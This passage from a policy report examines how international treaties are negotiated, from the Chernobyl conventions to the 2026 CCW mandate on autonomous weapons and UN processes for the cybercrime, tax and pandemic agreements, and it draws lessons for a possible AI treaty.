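The experts had plenty of written material to work from before they arrived. *Multilateral conventions* (Watanabe, 1987) traces the preparations back to a 1959 IAEA plan for emergency help. The agency circulated model agreements in 1967. The United States proposed a convention in 1981, two years after the accident at its Three Mile Island plant, but governments expected a binding text to take too long and settled for guidelines, which the agency published in 1984 (on mutual assistance) and 1985 (on reporting accidents). In 1986 the IAEA's secretariat supplied working drafts of both conventions, which the Australian expert called "invaluable".

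The speed also depended on what the experts left out:

- **Nuclear weapons.** Most delegations wanted the duty to notify to cover every kind of nuclear accident. Until the day before the final meeting, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one. The compromise was an article under which states "may notify" others of accidents that the duty does not cover. The five nuclear powers then promised to do so voluntarily, as Szasz's note in *International Atomic Energy Agency* records.
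- **A clear threshold.** The duty applies to a release across borders that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The text gives no figure, and the country where the accident happened makes the first judgement. The Swiss expert warned that European governments had interpreted existing radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl.
- **Compensation.** Neither convention made the state where an accident happened pay for the damage abroad. Luxembourg's expert thought it very unlikely that Luxembourg would sign the assistance convention for this reason. A year later, an IAEA committee still regarded a global convention on state liability as a longer-term possibility.
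- **Reactor safety.** The conventions deal with what governments do once an accident has happened. States did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.

India's expert complained of "congenital defects" in the texts but did not block them. The notification convention still created a real duty to report civilian nuclear accidents and accidents involving military reactors. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

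Other crises have had less effect. Three Mile Island led only to guidelines. Negotiators held the first session on the WHO pandemic agreement about two years after COVID-19 began to spread, and the talks took longer than the median in the table. After a 1986 scandal over toxic waste from a Swiss-based company, Switzerland, Hungary and Senegal proposed negotiations in 1987, and states adopted the Basel Convention in 1989. A crisis seems to help most reliably in getting a mandate to negotiate. It shortens the negotiation itself when governments already have a draft and can set aside their main disagreements.

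### Deadlines and ready-made drafts

Lechner and Wüthrich mention laboratory experiments in which formal deadlines led bargainers to agree sooner. They suggest elections can have a similar effect on leaders who want a deal to show to voters. The General Conference's special session gave the experts in Vienna a date to work towards, and the American expert told the final meeting that failing to compromise would be irresponsible.

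Kummer Peiry lists five environmental treaties for which the responsible body set a deadline. Negotiators met it for four of them: the conventions on climate, desertification, hazardous waste and mercury. But officials may set deadlines mainly when they expect success. Negotiators missed the January 2005 target for the global trade talks that began in Doha in 2001, and the end-of-2024 target for the plastics talks.

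Delegates can meet a deadline by trading concessions or by deleting whatever they disagree about. Trading is more likely when every important government prefers the probable compromise to having no treaty, and when only a few points remain open. A government that would be content with no treaty has little reason to make concessions as the deadline approaches. The others then have to weaken the text or go ahead without that government. Delegates in Vienna used both trading and deletion, keeping a firm duty to give notice of civilian accidents but making notification of weapons accidents optional.

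A treaty with few firm commitments can still be useful if it leads to something stronger. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained no concrete measures, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later, and its parties tightened them repeatedly as the science improved. The climate convention followed the same approach with slower results. Negotiators finished it in time for the 1992 Rio summit, but it set no binding targets for cutting emissions. The Kyoto Protocol added those in 1997, for industrialised countries only.

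A ready-made draft saves time on structure and wording, but it can't remove a conflict of interest. The Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals was the one treaty on Kummer Peiry's list whose negotiators missed their deadline, even though they had an unusually good starting point. Two UN bodies had written guidelines and run a voluntary scheme based on them for ten years, and their secretariats prepared a joint draft. Delegates may also drop a draft's most useful parts. In 1986, Argentina's expert complained that the notification convention had left out important recommendations from the IAEA's guidelines.

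### Which findings apply to AI

The result on finite duration probably applies best to an AI treaty, because the sample covered different fields and the mechanism has nothing to do with trade. An AI treaty that expired after five years might be much quicker to agree than a permanent one. Governments may also prefer not to fix rules indefinitely for a technology that changes so fast. But a reluctant government could wait for the treaty to lapse.

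The effect of the number of parties should also carry over to AI negotiations in direction, though not in size. The case is weaker for regions, because geography in the trade study stands in for differences between countries, and in AI the division between states with and without large developers may matter more. The evidence for the effects of income and openness to trade comes only from trade deals, and there is little reason to expect these effects in AI negotiations.

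The 279-day figure is also specific to trade. The reasoning behind it may still apply to an AI treaty, where almost every commitment would be new. But Lechner and Wüthrich found the effect only among democracies, so it is a poor guide to a negotiation that includes China.

Based on Simonelli's finding, the UN Secretary-General's call for a framework might be associated with longer talks if governments treat AI as a security matter, or shorter ones if they treat it more like health or telecommunications.

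A serious AI accident could plausibly lead to a fast treaty on notification and mutual help, as Chernobyl did in 1986. It would be less likely to lead quickly to limits on what developers may build. Even notification could be harder to agree on than it was after Chernobyl, when other countries could measure the fallout with their own instruments. The cause of an AI accident might remain in dispute for months, and the evidence might belong to a private company. To prepare, governments could agree now on voluntary guidelines for reporting AI accidents, including the threshold for reporting, which the experts in Vienna left undefined.

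## Negotiating mandates and the talks on autonomous weapons

A crisis may persuade governments to start talks, but they still have to agree on the wording of the mandate, and they often fight over single words. The wording matters because both supporters and opponents of a treaty can cite it for years afterwards.

### The parts of a mandate

A negotiating mandate usually combines a verb, a product, a scope, a deadline and a decision rule.

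The verb in a mandate determines how much the delegates have to do. A group told to "discuss" a subject only has to meet and talk, and any member can object to a draft text on the grounds that nobody authorised one. "Consider" is hardly stronger. "Formulate" and "elaborate" require a written result, and "negotiate" implies that governments will bargain until they agree on one. But the verb alone matters less than one might expect from the arguments about it. The General Assembly used "elaborate" in its mandates for the high seas agreement and the cybercrime convention, and both led to treaties because the text to be elaborated was a binding one.

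If the mandate calls for a "treaty", a "convention" or a "protocol" (a treaty attached to an earlier one), the result will be binding. An "instrument" may or may not be binding, so supporters of a treaty try to put "legally binding" in front of the word. Governments that cannot agree on which to negotiate often list several. In 2021 the WHO's members opened the pandemic talks with a mandate for "a WHO convention, agreement or other international instrument", which let them start work before settling which it would be.

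A mandate's scope determines which proposals delegates may consider. A narrow scope lets the chair keep out distractions, but it also lets opponents exclude subjects they find inconvenient. If the scope is vague, delegates can spend the whole negotiation arguing about what the treaty is for.

A deadline puts pressure on delegates, and it also ends the mandate. Governments then have to agree on a new one, which gives opponents another chance to refuse and supporters a chance to demand more. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, treated the expiry of an expert group's mandate in 2026 as the moment to move from discussion to negotiation.

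A mandate can also set its own decision rule, so the words "by consensus" in it may rule out a vote that the forum's general rules allow.

### A strong verb and no deadline

In December 1993 the General Assembly called for a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. Gerald Shannon, Canada's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, consulted the other members for more than a year and proposed a mandate in March 1995. Under the Shannon mandate, a committee would negotiate "a non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable treaty" banning production.

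The mandate was in strong terms, to "negotiate" a "treaty", but the members disagreed about its scope. Several nuclear powers wanted the ban to cover only future production. Pakistan and others wanted it to cover existing stocks too, since a ban on future production alone would make their disadvantage permanent. Shannon could not settle this, so he added to his report that the mandate did not stop any delegation from raising the question of stocks in the committee.

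That sentence got the mandate accepted and postponed the dispute. The mandate also required the treaty to be effectively verifiable. In 2004 the United States concluded that this was impossible and wanted to drop the requirement, a position it held until 2009. The mandate had no end date. The Conference has to agree on its programme of work each year, so the 1998 committee lapsed when the annual session ended, and some members would not agree to a new one without parallel talks on other subjects, such as weapons in space. In May 2009 the Conference adopted a programme that included the Shannon mandate, but Pakistan prevented the work from starting.

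Better drafting might not have saved these talks, because Pakistan's objection comes from its rivalry with India. Still, a government that wanted to delay never had to miss a deadline or ask for an extension.

### Fixed dates and an open legal form

Two weeks after Shannon reported, the parties to the UN climate convention adopted the Berlin Mandate. It left the legal form partly open ("a protocol or another legal instrument") but required the negotiators to finish in 1997, in time for the parties' third conference. It also limited the talks to strengthening the commitments of industrialised countries and ruled out new ones for developing countries.

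Developing countries insisted that the others keep to that clause. In Kyoto in December 1997 they rejected even an article that would have let them take on targets voluntarily. The negotiators met their deadline with the Kyoto Protocol, but five months earlier the US Senate had resolved, by 95 votes to none, that the United States should not sign an agreement that set new limits only for industrialised countries. The United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified the protocol. Exempting developing countries from new limits had made the mandate possible, but it also made the treaty unacceptable to the United States.

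In Durban in December 2011 the parties reversed the scope. Their new mandate called for "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force", applicable to all parties, by 2015. The European Union wanted a binding treaty and India did not want to commit to one. Brazil's chief negotiator suggested "an agreed outcome with legal force" in the final hours, as delegates huddled on the conference floor. Leaving the legal form open proved useful later because negotiators could decide clause by clause what should be binding, which they could hardly have done in Durban. The resulting Paris Agreement is a treaty that legally requires countries to submit climate targets but not to meet them.

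So a mandate can leave the legal form open and still lead to a treaty. But all the Durban options had some legal force, which made it hard for any government to argue for guidelines alone. The climate talks also worked by consensus, like the Conference on Disarmament, so that rule alone can't explain why they finished and the fissile material talks did not.

### Autonomous weapons from 2013 to September 2026

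Autonomous weapons can identify, select and attack a target without a person's intervention. The parties to the CCW took up the subject in 2013 with a mandate for experts "to discuss the questions" that the technology raised, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, which first met in November 2017. Each new mandate required a little more of the experts:

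| Year of decision | Task for the experts |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss" questions about the technology |
| 2016 | explore options and agree on "possible recommendations" |
| 2021 | consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, called the 2023 mandate "a carefully crafted formula" when he read it to diplomats, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Supporters of a treaty could point to the phrase "elements of an instrument" and to a reference to the CCW's existing protocols, all of which are binding, while opponents could point to "without prejudging its nature" and "other possible measures".

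Supporters also went to the General Assembly, where a majority can decide. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to four. The resolution, which the United States voted for, requested a report on governments' views. A second resolution, in 2024, passed by 166 votes to three and set up informal consultations in New York. On 29 October 2026 an Assembly committee called on the CCW's parties to start negotiating, by 163 votes to five with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. Few governments opposed these measures, but the votes could not give the CCW a mandate.

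In September 2025, 42 states in the expert group declared that they were ready to negotiate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70, including 66 parties to the CCW. The 66 have some legal significance because Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of the 128 parties, or at least 65, call a conference on a new protocol. However, states generally assume that such a conference would have to adopt the protocol by consensus, in which case a single state could still block it.

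Meanwhile the experts were drafting their elements. At the end of 2025 the group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), still had square brackets in the first line of its definition, and it included a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, Belgium urged delegations in March 2026 not to get caught up in deleting paragraphs through a "consensus spree".

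The group adopted its report on 4 September. The fullest account of its contents is *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Under the report, responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a machine, and states should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command. They should limit each operation's target types, duration and area, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much.

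The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, complained that the group had mostly restated general principles. The ICRC wanted two prohibitions that the report lacked, one on autonomous weapons that target people and another on those whose behaviour the user cannot predict. The second had broad support but was dropped from the final text. At a forum described in the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more hopeful and called the report a floor to build on.

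### Four timetables

The CCW's review conference, which meets about every five years and was due to open in Geneva on 16 November 2026, was to decide the next mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a one-year negotiation. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference committee on the subject, proposed a slower version (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States submitted its own plan on 4 November. The table compares these proposals with the mandate the conference adopted.

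| Text | Product | Due | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's committee chair | draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | non-binding instrument | first version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | instrument, legal status undecided | 2028 | 10 a year |

The adopted mandate has Schialer's date and the American number of meeting days. Twenty days over two years is short but not unreasonable, since states negotiated the whole nuclear ban treaty in about four weeks of formal sessions. The nuclear powers did not take part in those negotiations, which suggests that the number of days is not the main obstacle in the autonomous weapons talks.

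### From "negotiate a protocol" to "elaborate an instrument"

Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, the first day of the conference. The day before, Løvold (2026) had reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. The conference continued to meet but never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

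*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed history of the mandate's wording over the following days. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. The decisive meetings were closed, so some of the attributions rest on what delegates said in the corridors.

Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the proposal's operative parts were in square brackets. "Consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Another passage now suggested that the text would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Løvold blames the United States and Russia for this weakening, but doesn't say which of them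 was responsible for each bracket.

On Friday afternoon a new proposal for a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen. Hardly anyone seemed to know what the term meant, since the CCW is already a framework to which states attach protocols. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that the delegation had no instructions from Moscow that would allow it to agree to negotiations of any kind.

The states that wanted a treaty then made most of the concessions. They gave up the word "framework", then offered to accept an instrument that mixed binding and voluntary provisions, as long as everyone presumed it would be a protocol, and then dropped that presumption too. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".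 By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The conference ended just before five, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

Supporters lost more when they gave up "protocol" than when they later lost "negotiate", although most of the headlines were about "negotiate". If the mandate had specified a binding product, the verb "elaborate" would have been sufficient. Russia had even accepted that verb in 2021, for "possible measures".

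Under the final document, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, the experts will write an instrument that sets out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states can implement them. They will also consider whether those laws need further development. Their report must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group must adopt the report by consensus. Its first session runs from 1 to 5 March 2027, and the report is due at the parties' meeting in 2028.

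### The case against a treaty

The United States has opposed a binding treaty under several administrations. Its statement to the expert group, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), recommended cataloguing the risks of these weapons and ways to reduce them, and cited a 2017 paper on why the US delegation did not support a ban. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding instrument and pointed to basic disagreements among states.

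The United States made a fuller argument in its working paper of November 2026. It said that governments can revise a non-binding text more easily as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces use them properly, and that nobody has shown that these weapons need new legal limits.

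The time needed for ratification does not seem to be a strong reason to prefer the American plan. Under the seven states' schedule, which was optimistic, a draft protocol would have been ready in late 2027. If the parties had adopted it then and it had entered into force after 1.9 years, the median in the table of past treaties, it would have taken effect in late 2029, when the United States proposed to have the first version of a non-binding text. The argument about revision is stronger, because amending a treaty is slow and the technology is changing quickly.

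Russia contends that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. According to Jurist, it also cited its 2024 working paper, in which it argued that the expert group must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and work by consensus. Most governments at the conference replied that nobody designed the existing laws of war for automated targeting. All sides accept that those laws apply, but they disagree over whether the laws are specific enough. If Russia is right that they are, a protocol restating them should add little to its obligations. Its resistance makes more sense if it expects a protocol to settle questions that it would rather leave open.

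In its 2024 submission to the UN, Japan called for effective rules instead of binding provisions, and said that all the states concerned had to take part, including those with advanced technology. A protocol without the United States, Russia and China would not cover some of the most capable weapons, though it might still influence what other armies buy and how they use it.

### Whether the result is progress

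Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, welcomed the mandate as "a significant step forward" in a foreign ministry release that Ziegler reproduces. Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The mandates since 2013 partly support these assessments. The new one is the first to require the experts to produce an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The United States, which had wanted five years for a non-binding text, accepted two years and left the legal form open.

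Critics think the parties have only postponed the same argument. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said states had settled for a 14th year of talk. Løvold concludes that governments serious about regulating these weapons will have to look for another forum.

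The critics have the stronger argument, mainly because of the decision rule. A government that opposes a treaty can block the recommendation in the expert group or, failing that, block the protocol when the parties meet. Like the Geneva mandate, the Durban mandate left the legal form open, but it required the result to have legal force, whereas voluntary guidelines would fully satisfy the Geneva mandate.

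Even if every government agreed to a binding protocol, it would take time to enter into force. A CCW protocol does so six months after 20 states have consented to it. The protocol on blinding laser weapons was adopted in October 1995 and entered into force in July 1998. If the CCW's parties adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in November 2028 and it took equally long, it would bind the first states in the second half of 2031, almost 18 years after the parties first agreed to discuss the subject.

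## Negotiating inside the United Nations

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have been blocked in the CCW, but they already win votes in the UN General Assembly by large majorities, and the Assembly can open treaty negotiations itself. Governments can also negotiate in a specialised agency such as the WHO, or in the Conference on Disarmament.

### How each route works

Any member state can propose a General Assembly resolution to start treaty talks. One of the Assembly's main committees usually votes on the draft before the full Assembly does. The resolution creates either a conference, which can adopt a treaty itself, or an ad hoc committee, which sends its finished text back to the Assembly.

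A specialised agency is a legally separate organisation with its own members and governing body. At the WHO, for example, governments take a proposal to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all members, which can set up a negotiating body and later adopt its text by a two-thirds vote. The subject has to fall within the agency's field, so the WHO could negotiate a treaty on medical AI but probably not one on AI in general.

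The Conference on Disarmament controls its own agenda. The General Assembly can recommend a subject, as it did with fissile material, but negotiations start only if every member agrees.

| Route | Who can start talks | Who may take part | Who pays | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | a majority of the states voting | all 193 UN members | UN regular budget | usually two or three sessions a year, of up to two weeks each |
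| WHO | the World Health Assembly | all WHO members | WHO budget | as often as members decide |
| Conference on Disarmament | its 65 members, by consensus | members, plus observers if no member objects | UN regular budget | 24 weeks a year |

These budgets cover rooms, interpreters and a secretariat. Governments normally pay for their own delegates, though voluntary funds often help poorer countries with travel.

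The Conference on Disarmament has by far the most meeting time, and all nine nuclear-armed states belong to it, but it has not negotiated a treaty since the Comprehensive Test Ban in 1996. India blocked even that text, so Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote.

### The nuclear ban treaty

Supporters of a nuclear ban chose the General Assembly because they had no prospect of a negotiating mandate in the Conference on Disarmament. An Assembly working group met in Geneva during 2016 and recommended negotiations. On 23 December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold a conference the following year. The conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one on 7 July 2017, six and a half months after the Assembly's vote.

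None of the nuclear-armed states took part. On the opening day the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, stood outside the hall with allied diplomats and argued that a ban was unrealistic while countries such as North Korea kept their weapons. The Netherlands, the one NATO member to take part, cast the only vote against the treaty.

The talks went faster because the nuclear powers were absent. The delegates already agreed that nuclear weapons should be illegal, and they could postpone the hardest technical question, which was exactly how inspectors would verify that a country had destroyed its arsenal. Under the treaty, a nuclear-armed state that joined would negotiate a plan for verification, and the parties would choose an authority to oversee it.

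Supporters never expected the nuclear powers to sign at once. They hoped that a ban would stigmatise the weapons, as earlier treaties had done with landmines, and so put pressure on governments outside it. That approach is reasonable for a prohibition but would work less well for a reporting duty like the invented AI clause, which achieves little unless the states with large developers join.

### The cybercrime convention

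Russia proposed a UN convention on cybercrime against the wishes of the United States and the European Union. Many Western governments preferred an existing treaty, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001. The UN General Assembly authorized negotiations in a 2019 resolution, *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes*, which passed by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. The American delegate said there was "no consensus among member states on the need or value" of a new treaty, according to the Indian newspaper Udayavani.

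The votes of 79 governments, about two-fifths of the UN's members, were enough to start negotiations on a global treaty. Russia's AI governance resolution also received 79 votes in November 2026, and the same level of support could open treaty talks.

The opponents then stayed and fought over the rules. In May 2021 the Assembly debated a Russian draft that set out how the negotiating committee would work. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty* records three amendments to it:

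- Brazil proposed that the committee should need a two-thirds majority when consensus failed, instead of the simple majority that Assembly committees normally use. This passed by 88 votes to 42, with American and European support.
- The United Kingdom proposed removing a clause that would have let any single government keep out a particular non-governmental organisation. This passed by 82 votes to 33.
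- Caribbean states asked for some of the sessions to take place in New York instead of Vienna, where many small countries have no mission, and for help with the cost of attending. The Assembly agreed without a vote.

The resolution provided for at least six sessions of ten days each. The committee needed eight sessions and missed its first deadline. The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024. The United Nations describes this as more than five years of negotiation, counting from around the time of the mandate, but adoption came 2.8 years after the first substantive session.

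According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* (2026), Russia sought rules against extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities", but got a convention that covers hacking and fraud. The Russian government now plans to ratify it with reservations. The 60 governments that voted against the mandate failed to prevent the negotiations, but they gained a good deal of influence over the text by taking part.

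Critics still think the process was a mistake. The convention provides for a further protocol, and states will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating one. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, calls this another opening for Russia's "information control agenda". The dispute over outside groups has also returned. In January 2026 governments failed to agree on rules for the meetings of the convention's future parties, largely because they disagreed about the role of non-governmental organisations, as Anjum and Abdalla (2026) explain in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*

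### The high seas agreement

Governments spent much longer preparing for the high seas agreement. The General Assembly set up a working group in 2004, which met nine times between 2006 and 2015. Its members disagreed for years about whether a new treaty was necessary. The European Union mainly wanted protected areas in the open ocean, while developing countries wanted a share of the profits from marine genetic resources, such as deep-sea organisms whose compounds are used in medicines.

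In 2011 they agreed to treat these subjects as a package, together with environmental impact assessments and help for poorer countries, which meant neither side could settle its own subject and abandon the other. A preparatory committee worked on the possible contents of a treaty before the conference opened in September 2018.

The conference took 4.8 years, including a delay of about two years when the COVID-19 pandemic pushed the fourth session from March 2020 to March 2022. Without that delay, the negotiation would have lasted about as long as the median in the table of past treaties. It is hard to know whether the 12 years of earlier talks saved any time, but they settled which subjects the treaty would cover and gave reluctant governments time to change their minds. The United States, which had doubted the need for a treaty, took part in the conference and signed the treaty in 2023.

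An AI treaty could benefit from a similar package, such as safety rules combined with access to computing power for poorer countries. But 12 years of preparation would be far too long for a technology that changes within months.

### The pandemic agreement and its missing annex

The World Health Assembly set up negotiations on a pandemic agreement in December 2021, with a deadline of May 2024 that it later extended by a year. Its members adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, but only after postponing the most disputed part, an annex on sharing pathogens.

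Under the scheme, countries that discover a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would supply vaccines, tests and medicines through the WHO. The agreement already sets a target of 20% of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it donated. The annex has to specify who controls the samples and data, what manufacturers must sign, and when their obligations begin.

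The annex was due in May 2026, but governments could not agree, and on 22 May the World Health Assembly gave them another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). By July they had two competing proposals. Both include binding contracts with manufacturers and a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories. Under the African proposal, countries or regions would keep samples and data, and a company would have to sign a contract to share benefits before gaining access. The European Union's proposal differs on where to keep the material, how to use existing genetic databases and when companies would take on obligations.

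African governments regard access and benefits as "two inseparable pillars" (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). They fear that they would otherwise hand over data in an emergency and then wait for vaccines, as many did during COVID-19. EU negotiator Americo Zampetti has warned that "ideological polarisation" over access could derail the whole agreement (Cullinan, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*, 2026).

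The latest round of talks, from 2 to 13 November 2026, ended without an annex. *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told negotiators that they did not need a perfect system and could improve it later. But after the September round, several delegations had told Ramakrishnan (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026) that there was no reason to rush when the stakes were so high.

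States cannot sign the agreement until the annex exists, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Negotiations took 3.2 years to reach adoption. If governments finish the annex in May 2027, the total will be about 5.2 years, not counting ratification. Postponing the annex let governments announce a success in 2025, but it did not bring the agreement into force any sooner.

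AI negotiators could easily make the same choice. If they adopted the invented treaty with its threshold annex still blank, no company would have to report anything.

### The tax convention

The UN is also negotiating a convention on how countries tax multinational companies and very rich people. Most recent international tax rules come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mainly rich countries. African governments began moving the subject to the UN with a resolution in December 2022. Two years later an Assembly committee approved the negotiating mandate by 125 votes to nine, with 46 abstentions, according to IISD's *UNGA establishes negotiating committee for framework convention on international tax cooperation*.

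The talks opened in New York in February 2025. On the first day the United States said that the convention's goals were inconsistent with its priorities and that it would oppose the outcome. Its delegates then left the room (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Organizational Session for the Intergovernmental Negotiations for the UN Framework Convention*, 2025). *Legal and Procedural Lessons From International Treaties for Multilateral Tax Treaty Negotiations* (Di Filippo, Tombolesi and colleagues, 2025) reports that they encouraged other countries to leave too, but that none had done so by July 2025.

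The remaining governments spent most of that session on the decision rule. France and several other European countries wanted consensus, but lost by 98 votes to 42. Under the rule the committee adopted, delegates must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, the convention needs a simple majority and the two accompanying protocols need a two-thirds majority.

Majority voting has not removed the disagreements. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) reports that when the official leading the talks on one protocol reminded delegates in August 2026 that a majority could decide, some Europeans responded by asking for optional provisions. A government that expects to lose a vote can still try to make provisions optional so that it need not follow them. Delegates had already wondered in 2025 what the point of a multilateral agreement would be if all its provisions were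 optional, according to *Summary of the Third Session of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (Paul, Kantai and Boger Prado, 2025).

The timetable has nine sessions of up to ten working days between 2025 and 2027. The sixth is under way in Nairobi and runs until 11 December 2026. Delegates now have full drafts of the convention and both protocols, but they still disagree about which countries may tax what. In Nairobi, African governments wanted states to "adopt" measures against harmful tax practices rather than just "explore" them, but Mexico, Switzerland and others objected, according to the running updates in Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025).

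The texts are due at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. If the Assembly adopted them that December, the negotiation would have taken 2.8 years.

The American withdrawal may do less damage to the tax negotiations than a similar withdrawal would do to an AI treaty. A country can tax a foreign company's local sales without the consent of the company's home government, though it may face retaliation. Inspecting a data centre in the United States without American cooperation would be much harder.

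### The argument over using the UN

Supporters of the tax talks make perhaps the clearest case for the UN. In *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax* (Fabricius, 2026), Logan Wort, a former head of the African Tax Administration Forum, says that African countries had "a seat and no vote" in the OECD's wider forum and would have both at the UN. Kenya's delegates argue that many governments were absent when others wrote the existing rules. The same complaint would apply to AI rules written by a few countries with large developers. Governments may also find it easier to defend a treaty at home if they helped to write it.

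The UN also has staff who can organise technical work. Di Filippo and colleagues partly credit the Montreal Protocol to the UN's environment programme, which ran workshops and fact-finding missions and split the problem into smaller parts. Most groups of willing states would need to hire a secretariat to do this as readily.

Opponents reply that equal votes do not produce a treaty that works. Singapore said that countries would not widely adopt tax rules chosen by a simple majority, and South Korea expected the convention to fail without consensus. OECD members also object to duplicating agreements that already function. The opponents have a point about participation. A 1985 protocol on sulphur pollution, negotiated under a UN regional commission, set clear targets, but the United Kingdom and the United States, both major polluters, did not join.

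This objection is strongest when one or two absent countries could defeat the treaty's purpose, as they could with limits on advanced AI. But it applies to any forum that leaves those countries out. The UN's particular weakness is that a majority can start talks over a powerful government's opposition but cannot make that government stay. The United States stayed in the cybercrime talks and left the tax talks, so a contested mandate doesn't determine whether an opposing government will stay.

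Size causes practical problems too. With more than 100 delegations, even a short statement from each can fill a day. Governments also bring unrelated disputes into the negotiations. At the first tax session, Ukraine opposed Russia's election to the committee's bureau because of the war. Demands for parallel talks on other subjects held up the fissile material talks.

Meeting time is also scarce. The high seas conference had about 12 weeks of formal sessions in 4.8 years, and the cybercrime committee had about 16 weeks in 2.8 years. Delegates used some of the time between sessions to consult ministers and draft compromises, so they couldn't have met for 16 weeks in a row. But holding sessions twice as often might save a year or more if governments were willing to pay for the extra meetings and send the same experts to them.

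A shortage of time can also affect the content of an agreement. *Time and Compromise in UNCITRAL's Working Group III* (Mehranvar and Berge, 2025) follows a UN group that has worked since 2017 on reforming how foreign investors bring claims against governments. One proposal would let a tribunal make investors deposit money in case they lost and failed to pay the government's legal costs. Later drafts extended this to governments that made counterclaims, although most governments that commented opposed the extension. With few meetings left, the chair pressed for quick compromises, and supporters of the wider rule presented the existing draft as a compromise. Governments that disliked it had to use scarce meeting time to get it changed.

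## Coalition processes outside the United Nations

Willing states can also negotiate a treaty outside the UN in a standalone process, where a smaller core group hosts the meetings and writes the drafts. States banned anti-personnel landmines this way in 1997 and cluster munitions, which scatter small explosives over a wide area, in 2008. Both processes grew out of disappointing review conferences of the CCW, the forum where states failed in November 2026 to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

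### The landmine talks, meeting by meeting

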